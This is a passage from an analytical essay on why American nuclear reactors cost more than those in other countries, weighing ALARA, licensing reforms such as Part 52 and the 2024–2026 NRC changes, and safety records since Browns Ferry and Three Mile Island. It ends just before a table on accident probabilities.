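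Devanney's first reply is that nobody knows what Korean and Chinese reactors would have cost without ALARA, which is true. A duty that added 20 percent to the cost of every reactor would not show up in a comparison of countries that all have it. His second reply is that politicians in those countries can restrain the regulator. He says the head of a Korean company can complain to someone close to the president, who can then put pressure on the official responsible. He admits he knows little about the Chinese system but suspects it works in much the same way.

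The Korean commission that Devanney describes was created only in 2011, after most of the fall in Korean costs, though earlier governments probably had at least as much control over their regulators. More seriously, his reply changes the theory. If the effect of ALARA depends on who supervises the regulator, ALARA is not the whole cause of high costs, and a country could try changing the supervision instead of the principle.

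Countries seem to apply the same words differently. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) says that regulators and companies have often minimised doses, although the principle requires them to weigh doses against costs and other considerations. A British government review reached a similar conclusion, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The review found that nuclear projects cost more in Britain than in competing countries and that the principle sometimes works as a "ratchet". It gives the example of 2006, when Britain lowered its dose targets because average doses had fallen, not because scientists had found the risk to be greater.

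The British case supports the view that ALARA can be costly where officials apply it rigidly. It does not show how much of the cost difference comes from radiation rules, because the review also criticised other requirements and a general aversion to risk.

### The same reactor in China and the United States

Most international comparisons are hard to interpret because the reactor designs differ. Comparisons of the AP1000 largely avoid this problem because utilities in the United States and China bought it from Westinghouse at about the same time. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, compares the two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia with the first two at Sanmen in eastern China.

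| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Sanmen 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned construction time | About 4 years | About 4.5 years |
| Actual time, first reactor | 10.3 years | 9.4 years |
| First cost estimate | $14 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Final cost | $35 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Overnight cost per kilowatt | About $11,000 | About $2,440 |

Spangler and colleagues describe the Chinese cost as "an order of magnitude lower", but their own totals differ by a factor of about five. (The figures combine dollars from different years, which changes the ratio only slightly.)

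A gap this large shows that the AP1000 does not have to cost $11,000 per kilowatt everywhere, and that a long delay does not necessarily make a reactor that expensive. The Chinese reactors took twice as long as planned, with late design changes, new safety reviews after the Fukushima accident in Japan and trouble with the coolant pumps, but they went only about 54 percent over budget, compared with 150 percent at Vogtle.

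The comparison is less useful for isolating the effect of regulation. Chinese construction workers earn much less than American ones, and China had been building reactors continuously while American suppliers had mostly left the business. The plants also differed slightly. The NRC required the American version to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, while the first Chinese reactors kept the original design. Meeting that requirement is a cost of regulation, but Spangler and colleagues do not estimate it. Vogtle's owners also needed more than 180 amendments to their licence, many because construction began before the design was complete.

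Exchange rates could also account for part of the gap. If a given sum buys one and a half times as much labour and material in China as the official exchange rate implies, Sanmen would cost the equivalent of about $3,660 per kilowatt. Vogtle would then be three times as expensive instead of four and a half, which is still a large enough difference to need an explanation.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed the builders of successful and failed projects to find out why costs differ between countries. The journalist Jeff McMahon reports that they found costs of $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and more than $8,000 in the West. Costs were low in the Emirates even though a Korean company built the reactors there, far from its own workforce and regulator. The researchers attributed the West's higher costs mainly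 to unfinished designs, poor construction management and weak supply chains, rather than to regulation. But people in the industry can more easily describe a failed project than estimate what it would have cost under other rules.

China's later AP1000 reactors suggest that experience matters too. Their builders have reached the early construction milestones in about half the time the first group took, and expect to finish in under five years. The rules did not become obviously looser between the two groups, so repetition and better preparation probably account for much of the improvement. However, most of the later reactors were unfinished when Spangler and colleagues wrote, and the first group's worst delays came late in construction.

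### Too few countries and too many differences

These studies cover only eight countries, too few to separate the possible causes statistically. State ownership, cheap loans, standard designs and limited public hearings tend to go together, so an analyst who credits one can seldom rule out the others. Adding reactors does not help much. South Korea's reactors, for example, mostly had the same owner and regulator, so they are closer to one observation than to two dozen.

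The countries where reactors appear cheapest also disclose the least about their costs. A state company may get land, loans or equipment below market price, which makes its construction look more efficient than it is. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* accepts that low wages, direct state finance and top-down planning are unlikely to transfer to the United States. A low Chinese price therefore does not show what a reactor built in the United States would cost under Chinese rules.

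### Politics after Chernobyl

Some economists have tried to get around this problem by studying a sudden event that affected many countries at once. The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 frightened people in many other countries without changing the cost of their existing reactors. Such research is rare. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies of how accidents affect nuclear policy.

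*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compares the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries that had built at least one reactor. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, the yearly change fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country, depending on the method. In the other 19, it fell by at most 0.3.

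The study suggests that coal, oil and gas interests used the public's fear to turn politicians against nuclear power. In the United States, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became less likely to vote for nuclear power, but only after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and the effect was strongest in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against nuclear power more often. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that nuclear investment slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

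The timing seriously weakens this explanation for the United States. Reactors take so long to build that the number in operation mostly reflects decisions made about ten years earlier. American utilities placed their last orders in 1978, so growth would have stopped soon after 1986 even without Chernobyl. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), an economist's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, overlooks this lag and takes the same data as evidence that Chernobyl ended American construction.

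Chernobyl had a clearer effect in Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and the last reactors closed by 1990. France is harder to classify because, although it also built fewer reactors after 1986, nuclear plants already produced most of its electricity by then and it needed few more. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats the accident as only one of several causes.

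The evidence on votes and speeches is more convincing than the count of reactors, because it compares politicians within the same country. But Makarin and colleagues do not show that any of those votes stopped a reactor or made one more expensive. Their division between democracies and other countries also depends on the year they chose. South Korea counts as a non-democracy because of its government in 1985, but it held free presidential elections two years later and kept building reactors for decades.

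## What happened when the licensing rules were changed

If a rule made reactors slow or expensive to build, changing it should make later reactors faster or cheaper to build. The United States has changed its licensing rules several times since the 1980s, but utilities have built so few reactors since then that only one change, the combined licence, has had anything close to a full test.

### The backfit rule

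Builders in the 1970s complained about new requirements for plants that the regulator had already approved. The AEC had adopted a rule on these changes, known as backfits, in 1970, but its staff seldom applied it formally. In 1985 the NRC replaced it with a stricter rule. Staff who want to add a requirement at an approved plant must now show that it would substantially increase safety and that the gain justifies the cost. A federal court struck the rule down in 1987 because it seemed to let the agency weigh costs even against the minimum level of safety that the law requires. The NRC reissued it in 1988, making clear that cost does not count when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public or to make a plant comply with existing rules.

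Suppose a modification would cost $2 million and avert an expected 100 person-rem over the rest of a plant's life. At the NRC's current value of $5,200 per person-rem, the benefit is $520,000, so the proposal fails. But if the commissioners decide that adequate protection requires the modification, the owner has to pay for it.

The cost-comparison rule can stop the NRC from demanding an expensive change only if the commissioners regard the change as an improvement rather than a necessity. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, the NRC ordered every American plant to keep extra portable pumps and generators, and treated most of this as necessary for adequate protection. Its staff also wanted filters on the containment vents of some reactors, but that proposal had to pass the cost comparison, and the commissioners dropped it in 2015.

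Nobody can say how much the rule would have saved during the construction boom, because by 1985 most of the plants hurt by backfits were finished, nearly finished or abandoned, and no utility was ordering new ones.

### One licence instead of two

In 1989 the NRC created a new licensing process, known as Part 52 after its place in the federal code, which was supposed to bring standard designs and more stability. The old procedure required one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. A speaker at an NRC meeting traced it to federal rules for communications towers, which had the same two steps. Opponents challenged Part 52 in court and lost in 1992, and Congress wrote its main features into law the same year.

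Under Part 52, a vendor can have a reactor design certified before anyone orders it, and a utility can have a site approved before it chooses a reactor. The utility then applies for a combined licence to build and operate the plant. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the utility must carry out and the result each must give, such as the flow a pump must deliver. The utility reports each result to the NRC, whose inspectors check a sample. Opponents can still ask for a hearing before the plant loads fuel, but they have to show that the plant has not met, or will not meet, one of the required results.

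Most arguments about the site, the design and the evacuation plan therefore take place before construction. The new rules were meant to prevent a repeat of the disputes at Shoreham and Seabrook.

### Vogtle and Summer

Two groups of utilities tried the new process with the same reactor design, the Westinghouse AP1000. Georgia Power led the project at Vogtle. The company SCANA and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper planned the other at V.C. Summer in South Carolina.

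| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Summer 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined licence | February 2012 | March 2012 |
| Planned start of service | 2016 and 2017 | 2016 and 2019 |
| First cost estimate | $14 billion | Roughly $10 billion |
| Outcome | In service July 2023 and April 2024, for about $35 billion | Abandoned in July 2017, after about $9 billion |

The combined licence shortened the wait for permission to operate a finished reactor, as it was designed to do. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) found that the agency gave permission about a week after Georgia Power gave notice that a reactor at Vogtle had met all its criteria. Seabrook had waited 41 months. If one reactor accounts for half of Vogtle's $35 billion cost and investors earn 7 percent a year, each idle month would cost about $100 million, and a wait as long as Seabrook's would have added more than $4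 billion.

The same staff concluded that regulation had caused no "unnecessary" delay to construction. The agency was judging itself, and "unnecessary" leaves room for delays it thought were justified. The staff also acknowledged that the wording of some criteria was vague or too restrictive and took extra time to interpret, and that inspectors lost time "chasing" particular tests whenever the construction schedule moved.

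Inspection became quicker with practice. By the time each reactor had permission to operate, the two main categories of direct inspection had taken about 31,550 hours at Vogtle 3 and 17,200 at Vogtle 4, a fall of 45 percent. At $300 an hour, roughly what the NRC charged, even the Vogtle 3 inspections would cost less than $10 million. Inspectors' fees were a trivial part of the overrun, though builders spend far more on the work needed to satisfy inspectors.

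The project had problems that a different licence could hardly have prevented. A certified design settles a reactor's safety features, but crews also need thousands of detailed drawings, and many of these did not exist when work began. Bechtel reviewed the Summer project for its owners in 2015 and found that the engineering was incomplete and that crews often could not build from the drawings they received. Part 52 made this old problem worse in one respect, because the licence fixed the design in such detail that many corrections needed a formal amendment. NRC staff say they nearly always finished reviewing these by the date the utility requested, but the utility still had to prepare each request.

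Westinghouse had planned to save time by having factories build large sections of the plant, called modules, which crews would then assemble on site. According to Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, which draws on an Energy Department report, modules arrived late, incomplete or both. In some periods, 40 to 80 percent of the components tested at Vogtle failed and needed repair.

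When Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, the owners lost the protection of a fixed-price contract (Echols, 2024, *Vogtle 3 & 4 Challenges Faced & Overcome*). The other troubles Echols lists include a workforce that had to start again after thirty years without new reactors, competition for skilled labour, and the pandemic. Only one concerns licensing, a delay of at least ten months after Fukushima. Echols sat on the Georgia commission that allowed the project to continue, so he had reason to prefer causes that nobody in Georgia could have controlled.

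After the bankruptcy, Summer's owners abandoned their project, while Vogtle's owners continued with theirs. The two projects had the same reactor design, the same supplier and licences issued seven weeks apart, so licensing cannot explain why only Vogtle produced electricity. Vogtle's owners had greater financial resources, federal loan guarantees, and a state commission that let them continue.

### The aircraft-impact rule

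Some supporters of nuclear power still blame the NRC for what happened at Vogtle, because of a rule it adopted in June 2009. The rule required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if someone deliberately crashed a large airliner into the plant, and to limit the damage through the design. The NRC had already certified the AP1000 in 2006, and both groups of utilities had signed construction contracts in 2008.

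*Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* (Adams, 2014) argues that this rule made every existing schedule and budget obsolete. Westinghouse had to redesign the shield building around the reactor using construction methods untried on this scale, and the foundation design could not be finalised until the NRC approved the new design in December 2011. Meanwhile, factories were making components and the owners were paying interest. Adams, a former naval officer who campaigns for nuclear power, also notes that the NRC exempted plants that already held a construction permit. It reasoned that redesigning a half-built plant would be an unwarranted burden because the rule was not needed for adequate protection. Vogtle and Summer had contracts and a certified design but no licence yet, so the exemption did not cover them.

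Adams is right about that gap. The protection against backfits came with an approval, some years after the companies had committed their money. But the redesign explains much less of the delay than he claims. Westinghouse had applied to amend the design in 2007, two years before the rule, so the AP1000 was already under review. The new design had been approved by the time crews poured Vogtle 3's first safety-related concrete in 2013, and the schedule slipped by more than six years after that. The unfamiliar shield building may have caused some of that later trouble, but the first AP1000 in China kept the original design and still took twice as long as planned. Adams wrote in 2014 that construction was moving as fast as predicted, but delays over the next three years disproved this.

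The NRC is now preparing to drop the 2009 aircraft-crash requirement. Under *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the requirement will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it. The NRC argues that cockpits and airports are more secure than they were in 2009, that other rules already deal with fires and explosions from a crash, and that it never quantified the requirement's benefits. Two state agencies were among those who objected. Critics replied that the other rules concern how operators respond to a crash, while the 2009 rule requires designers to consider one before anything is built. The NRC partly agreed with the critics but went ahead with the change.

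Repeal may save little on the next AP1000, because the NRC has already approved its shield building and going back to a lighter one would require new engineering and another review. A company starting a new design could benefit more.

### What the new process left alone

| Problem at earlier plants | Experience at Vogtle |
|---|---|
| Finished plant waits for a licence | Largely solved: about a week |
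| Dispute over evacuation late in construction | Moved to before construction |
| New rules for approved plants | Reduced, but the aircraft rule came between the contracts and the licence |
| Construction starts with an unfinished design | Remained, with licence amendments as an added burden |
| Faulty parts and rework | Remained |
| Supplier cannot bear the cost of its mistakes | Remained, and ended in bankruptcy |

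Vogtle avoided both late hearings and the second licence, yet it was still among the most expensive nuclear plants ever built. This is strong evidence that they were not the main reason for high costs. It is much weaker evidence about the content of the rules, because Part 52 did not relax the requirements for containment, earthquake resistance or quality assurance. Nordhaus, Devanney and others who blame those requirements can say that nobody has yet tried their remedy.

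### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024. The act sets deadlines for some combined licences, mainly those that repeat an approved design at an existing nuclear site. The NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting the application, complete any hearing within two years, and decide within 25 months. The act also gave the agency more freedom in hiring and pay.

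Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 goes further, replacing the NRC's nonbinding schedules with fixed deadlines of 18 months for a decision on any new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing reactor in operation. The order also tells the agency to rewrite its regulations wholesale and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

Some of the resulting changes are large and some are housekeeping. By early December 2026 the main ones stood as follows:

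| Change | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural rule, November 2025 | Deletes duplicate or outdated provisions | In force |
| Part 53 | Optional licensing route for any type of reactor | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Mandatory hearings | Drops the environmental findings that a hearing had to make | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Military and Energy Department test data | Lets applicants reuse results from demonstration reactors | Final in October 2026 |
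| Contested hearings | Starts hearings before the staff's review ends | Final in October 2026, due to take effect in early December |
| Safety committee | Narrows the outside experts' reviews | Issued in November 2026, comments open until 17 December |
| Licensing overhaul | Rewrites rules on construction, siting and oversight | Proposed in July 2026, final rule due 26 February 2027 |

The November 2025 rule mattered mostly as a signal. *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the NRC issued the rule without asking for public comment, although one change affected what companies may keep confidential.

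Congress ordered Part 53 in 2019, before the present campaign. Regulators wrote the existing rules for water-cooled reactors, so designers who use sodium, gas or molten salt often had to ask for exemptions. Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official quoted by the American Nuclear Society, calls regulating by exemption "inherently inefficient". Under Part 53, set out in the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), applicants can instead carry out a comprehensive risk assessment and show that the plant performs well enough, without having to match a prescribed set of equipment.

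Two of the changes revise the hearing process that developed in the 1970s. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, the AEC added a list of environmental findings to the mandatory hearing on each construction permit. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) argues that the court only required the agency to treat environmental and safety questions alike. The NRC concludes that it can drop the environmental findings because its rules no longer prescribe safety findings for these hearings. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes a companion policy that encourages the public to take part earlier.

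The other change concerns hearings in which someone opposes the licence. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed starting a hearing as soon as a board admits a contention. Boards had usually waited for the staff to finish its review. The schedule allows a second round for objections that arise later. The final rule aims to complete most cases in about a year, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), Newsroom America's reprint of the agency's announcement.

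Running the hearing alongside the review is sensible and close to the early public involvement that Ehrlich favoured. It also makes opponents' work harder, because they must present more of their evidence at the outset, before they can read the staff's conclusions about the plant.

The July 2026 proposal would change more of what builders have to do. The NRC would focus its construction oversight on the systems that matter most to safety, and builders could begin some site work once the agency had accepted an application. The proposal would also update quality-assurance standards and allow licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20. Quality assurance is part of the indirect spending behind most of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987, so this rule could test the engineers' explanation in a way that Part 52 did not. The rule is running late. A December 2025 schedule from the Nuclear Innovation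 Alliance (2025) gave 23 November 2026, the executive order's deadline, for the final version, but by September the Alliance listed the February date.

### How much faster reviews have become

In March 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit to TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, for a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The company had applied two years earlier. NRC staff finished the safety review in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Vogtle's combined licence had taken nearly four years.

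This is a real improvement, but the new rules contributed little to it. Most of the review took place before Part 53 and the hearing reforms existed, so the speed came mainly from managers prioritising the project and from the staff's preparation. The permit was also issued under the old two-step process, so TerraPower must obtain an operating licence later and accepts some of the risk that Part 52 was meant to remove. The pace is fast only by recent standards, since unopposed applications in the early 1970s took an average of 24 months.

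Deadlines can also make reviews look faster than they are. The ADVANCE Act's deadline runs from the date the NRC formally accepts an application. If the agency and the company settle difficult questions beforehand, the official review gets shorter, but the company may wait just as long. A fair comparison would measure the time from the first serious discussions with the regulator, but no such data exist for the new reactors.

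### Independence and staffing

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, presents speed as part of the agency's duty. FedScoop reports that he told Congress the country urgently needs more energy because of AI data centres and industrial growth. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) describes him using the phrase in its headline to defend the NRC's autonomy, while arguing that demand for power requires faster licensing. He maintains that the agency can license reactors faster without lowering its standards. The hearing rule partly supports him, since it doesn't change the requirements for a licence.

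Critics worry that the White House now directs an agency that Congress designed to be independent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. The executive order required the NRC to work on its new rules with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency. When the NRC set an expiry date for the aircraft rule, it wrote that it "lacks any discretion over whether to undertake this sunsetting rule", because the president had ordered one, but that it could still decide whether to extend the requirement. The NRC's inspector general lists reforming the rules while ensuring "regulatory integrity" first among the agency's challenges.

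The November rule would also narrow the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that pressed for answers about earthquakes at Diablo Canyon. The committee would concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supports the change. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, counts 85 licence renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. It is reasonable to save experts' time on routine renewals, but the narrower role is a concern because Diablo Canyon was an ordinary water-cooled reactor, and the danger there came from the site.

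People on both sides worry about staffing. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees in the two years to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts, or 7 percent, which implies a workforce of about 2,800 before the cut. The agency had made little use of the hiring powers that Congress gave it in the ADVANCE Act. It had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, but had not used its new authority to hire directly or to raise pay. Officials told the GAO that they first had to finish a reorganisation and a planning tool, and the tool was behind schedule.

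The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more reactors, calls the loss of senior staff "highly concerning" and expects it to delay projects. The AEC's reviews grew longer in the late 1960s, when its caseload grew faster than its staff. Fixed deadlines prevent reviews from lengthening in the same way, so an overstretched staff would have to refuse more applications, send them back before the deadline starts to run, or review them less closely. Less careful review is the dangerous option and would be the hardest for outsiders to notice.

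### Faster reviews and cheaper plants

The reforms' effect on cost will take longer to measure than their effect on review times, because a plant's full cost is known only once it is running. For reactors licensed in 2026, that will be around 2030 at the earliest. Until then there are only estimates of the effect, and the available ones are small. The NRC expected its changes to contested hearings to save the industry, the public and the government a total of $51.7 million over five years, which is about 0.15 percent of what Vogtle cost.

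A shorter review saves more than hearing expenses, because it also reduces the interest on money already spent. Suppose that a company has spent $500 million by the time it applies and pays 7 percent a year for it. A review that is two years shorter saves about $70 million, or half of one percent of a $14 billion plant. (The company also starts selling electricity two years earlier, and some investors may only come forward if they can count on a prompt decision.)

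Larger savings would have to come from construction. Spangler and colleagues project costs and construction times if American companies kept building AP1000s in pairs. In their moderate case, the second pair would cost $10,000 per kilowatt, the third $7,800 and the fourth $6,200, compared with about $11,000 at Vogtle. Construction time would fall from seven years for the second pair to five and a half for the fourth. They attribute the savings to standard designs, prefabrication and lessons carried from one project to the next. They warn that investors should not rely on the figures, and that a long gap between projects would erase much of the gain. According to Power Magazine, repetition would probably not be enough, because the design is inherently expensive.

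If the next reactors are cheaper, people will argue about why, as they have about why costs rose, because the licensing overhaul, the repeal of ALARA, tax credits, repeat orders and rising demand for power are all arriving within a few years of one another. A company could make the effect of the rule changes clearer by publishing what the same plant would cost under the old and new quality-assurance and shielding rules.

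## Accident and operating records: what the rules bought

A rule that makes reactors more expensive may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Two accidents in the 1970s led to many of the requirements that critics blame for high costs. The operating records of American plants since then give some idea of what those requirements achieved.

### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks. The flame set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal around electrical cables, and the fire spread along the cables into the first reactor's building. It burned for more than seven hours and, according to the NRC, nearly disabled that reactor's safety equipment. Operators kept the core covered with water using pumps that were not part of the emergency system.

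Designers duplicate safety systems so that one works if another fails, but this helps only if the same event cannot disable both. At Browns Ferry, cables for several systems ran close together. The NRC came to treat fire as a "common mode" cause of failure, meaning one that can disable several safeguards at once.

A year and a day before the fire, AEC staff recorded that the cabling fell short of the plant's own safety report and of good industry practice, but nobody corrected it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*. Enforcing existing commitments might have done as much good here as a new rule.

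After the fire, an NRC review group led by Stephen Hanauer published its lessons in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976). The NRC issued fire guidelines that May and extended them to older projects in February 1977. In 1980 it adopted a binding rule requiring better fire detection and suppression, so that a single fire would be less likely to disable both a safety system and its backup.

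### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor then shut down automatically, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the rising pressure, then stuck open. Control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping.

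No instrument measured the water level above the core. The operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank, and that level was high even though the reactor was losing water. They feared the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level in the reactor fell, and the core overheated and partly melted.

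About two million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem, and the most exposed person at the site boundary received less than 100 millirem. Scientists dispute whether the linear model holds at such low doses. If it does, the NRC's risk figure implies about one eventual death. The containment building, which the rules already required, kept most of the radioactive material inside.

Operators made serious mistakes, but investigators also blamed their training and the regulator. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the training met NRC standards and that the standards were "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant. Its licensing reviews had focused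 on large, sudden failures such as a broken main pipe, but the Three Mile Island reactor lost its water through a small valve. The number of rules had grown in the 1970s, but they had not covered the most pressing risks.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the staff there had also cut back the emergency water, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island. Learning from experience became one of the main themes of the Kemeny commission's recommendations, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

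The NRC responded with requirements for better operator training, clearer control-room instruments and more reliable valves and backup water supplies. It put at least two resident inspectors at every site and required the emergency plans that later delayed Shoreham and Seabrook. Utilities had to make many of these changes to plants already under construction. They also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants, accredits their training programmes and circulates reports of mishaps.

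### Changes in the operating record

The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* compares 1985 with 2007:

| Measure | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant events per reactor | Almost 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all reactors | More than 500 | About 50 |
| Total worker dose (1985 = 100) | 100 | Less than 20 |

A significant event is one with serious safety implications, such as damaged safety equipment or a shutdown with complications. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the average number of these events has been almost zero for more than 25 years, so most of the improvement came before the late 1990s.

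Owners must also report many less serious problems. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found that the average reactor filed about five of these reports a month in the mid-1980s and about one every three months after 2001. Looser reporting rules do not explain the drop, because the only major change to them took effect in 2001, after the steepest fall.

Plants also ran much more of the time. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. According to the Energy Information Administration, the national average was 56 percent in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Nuclear News put it above 90 percent in May 2026.

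Most of these series begin too late to compare plants before and after Three Mile Island. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) makes that comparison using records from 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. It examines unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, or rapid emergency shutdown. A scram strains equipment and depends on safety systems that may fail, so frequent scrams raise the risk of a serious accident.

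David and colleagues measured how long each reactor ran before an unplanned outage, adjusting for the time since refuelling and the length of the previous shutdown. A simple count of outages would have been misleading, because reactors spent more time out of service after the accident and could not shut down unexpectedly while already off. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk of an unplanned outage was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91.

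### Regulators, INPO and managers

David and colleagues give two reasons to think the reforms caused much of this improvement. First, the improvement accelerated in the late 1980s, when the plants were about ten years old or older. Gains from experience alone should have slowed by then, whereas reforms in training and equipment took years to complete. Second, the worst plants improved most, and the NRC and INPO had the most reason to press those plants. The NRC also shut several plants for years in the late 1980s, which gave other owners a strong reason to improve theirs.

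Neither reason separates the NRC's effect from INPO's. Every utility that owned or was building a reactor had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so no group of plants had one overseer without the other. The two also worked on the same problems, including training. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 by 1988. Utilities paid for this partly because the NRC required better training and partly because INPO checked it.

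Management mattered too. At ten of the eleven sites with more than one reactor in the sample, the reactors had similar outage risks. Reactors of similar design and age differed much more when different utilities ran them. Regulation may still have helped if inspectors made owners replace poor managers.

The clearest evidence about a single NRC requirement comes from *Managing Safety-Related Disruptions*, a study of 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998. In 1988 the NRC told every operator to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which traces combinations of failures that could damage the core and estimates how likely each is. After operators submitted their assessments, safety-related disruptions fell by 8 to 27 percent a month. The study allows for general trends over time, but since every operator had to comply, its estimate depends on how well it separates the effect of the assessments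 from other improvements in those years.

The cause of the fall in worker doses is harder to identify. Doses were already falling before ALARA became an enforceable duty in 1991, and by then INPO was already comparing plants by total dose. Workers receive much of their dose during refuelling and repairs, so fewer breakdowns and shorter outages would have reduced it even without any effort to limit exposure.

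### Electricity markets

Starting in the late 1990s, many states let power companies compete on price, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. These producers lost sales whenever a reactor stopped, whereas utilities with regulated prices could often recover their costs even when a reactor performed badly. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that operating performance rose by 10 percent with deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it, mainly because outages became shorter.

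The typical sale took place around 2001, when the average capacity factor was already more than 30 percentage points above its 1980 level. The sales can therefore explain only the last part of the improvement, although owners who expected competition may have started improving performance earlier.

Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*) compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received lower doses. But after correcting what they considered errors in research of this kind, Lei and Tsai (2019, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*) found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect became statistically insignificant when they left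 out 2008 and 2009.

Competition therefore may not have made reactors safer, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous. Hausman stresses that this result depends on the NRC. Owners avoid safety problems partly because the agency can shut down their plants. Profit alone gives them too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability for one.

### Did stricter licensing produce safer plants?

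Most of these studies concern plant operation, whereas the cost dispute is mainly about design and construction. Benson is an exception. He compared the time the NRC took to review each plant's operating licence with the number of problems the plant reported between 1984 and 2020. A review that took 1 percent longer was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reports.

The average review lengthened nearly fourfold, from about 21 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling to 82 months for applications filed after it. Benson estimates that an increase of that size corresponds to 42 percent fewer reports, but he does not claim that the longer reviews caused the difference. The operating-licence review ran alongside construction, so a slow builder could also have a long review. His result held when he accounted for construction time and cost.

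Benson found no such link for the length of construction-permit reviews or for state governments' participation in licensing, although reviews were longer where states were more active. This supports critics who think some of the delay achieved little. However, states often objected to evacuation plans, and a better plan would reduce the harm from an accident without changing the number of equipment problems. The method also cannot detect the benefit of a rule that applied to every reactor at once, such as the one on emergency cooling.

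Newer reactors did not report fewer problems than older ones, even though their designers had to meet stricter rules. This makes it harder to credit those rules with the improvement in daily operation. But the NRC had also made older plants install some of the same equipment, and much of that equipment is meant for accidents so rare that event reports would hardly reflect its value.

### What decades without a disaster can show

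No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. With about 100 reactors running for 45 years, that is roughly 4,500 reactor-years. The table shows how likely such a record would be at different levels of risk, if accidents happen independently:

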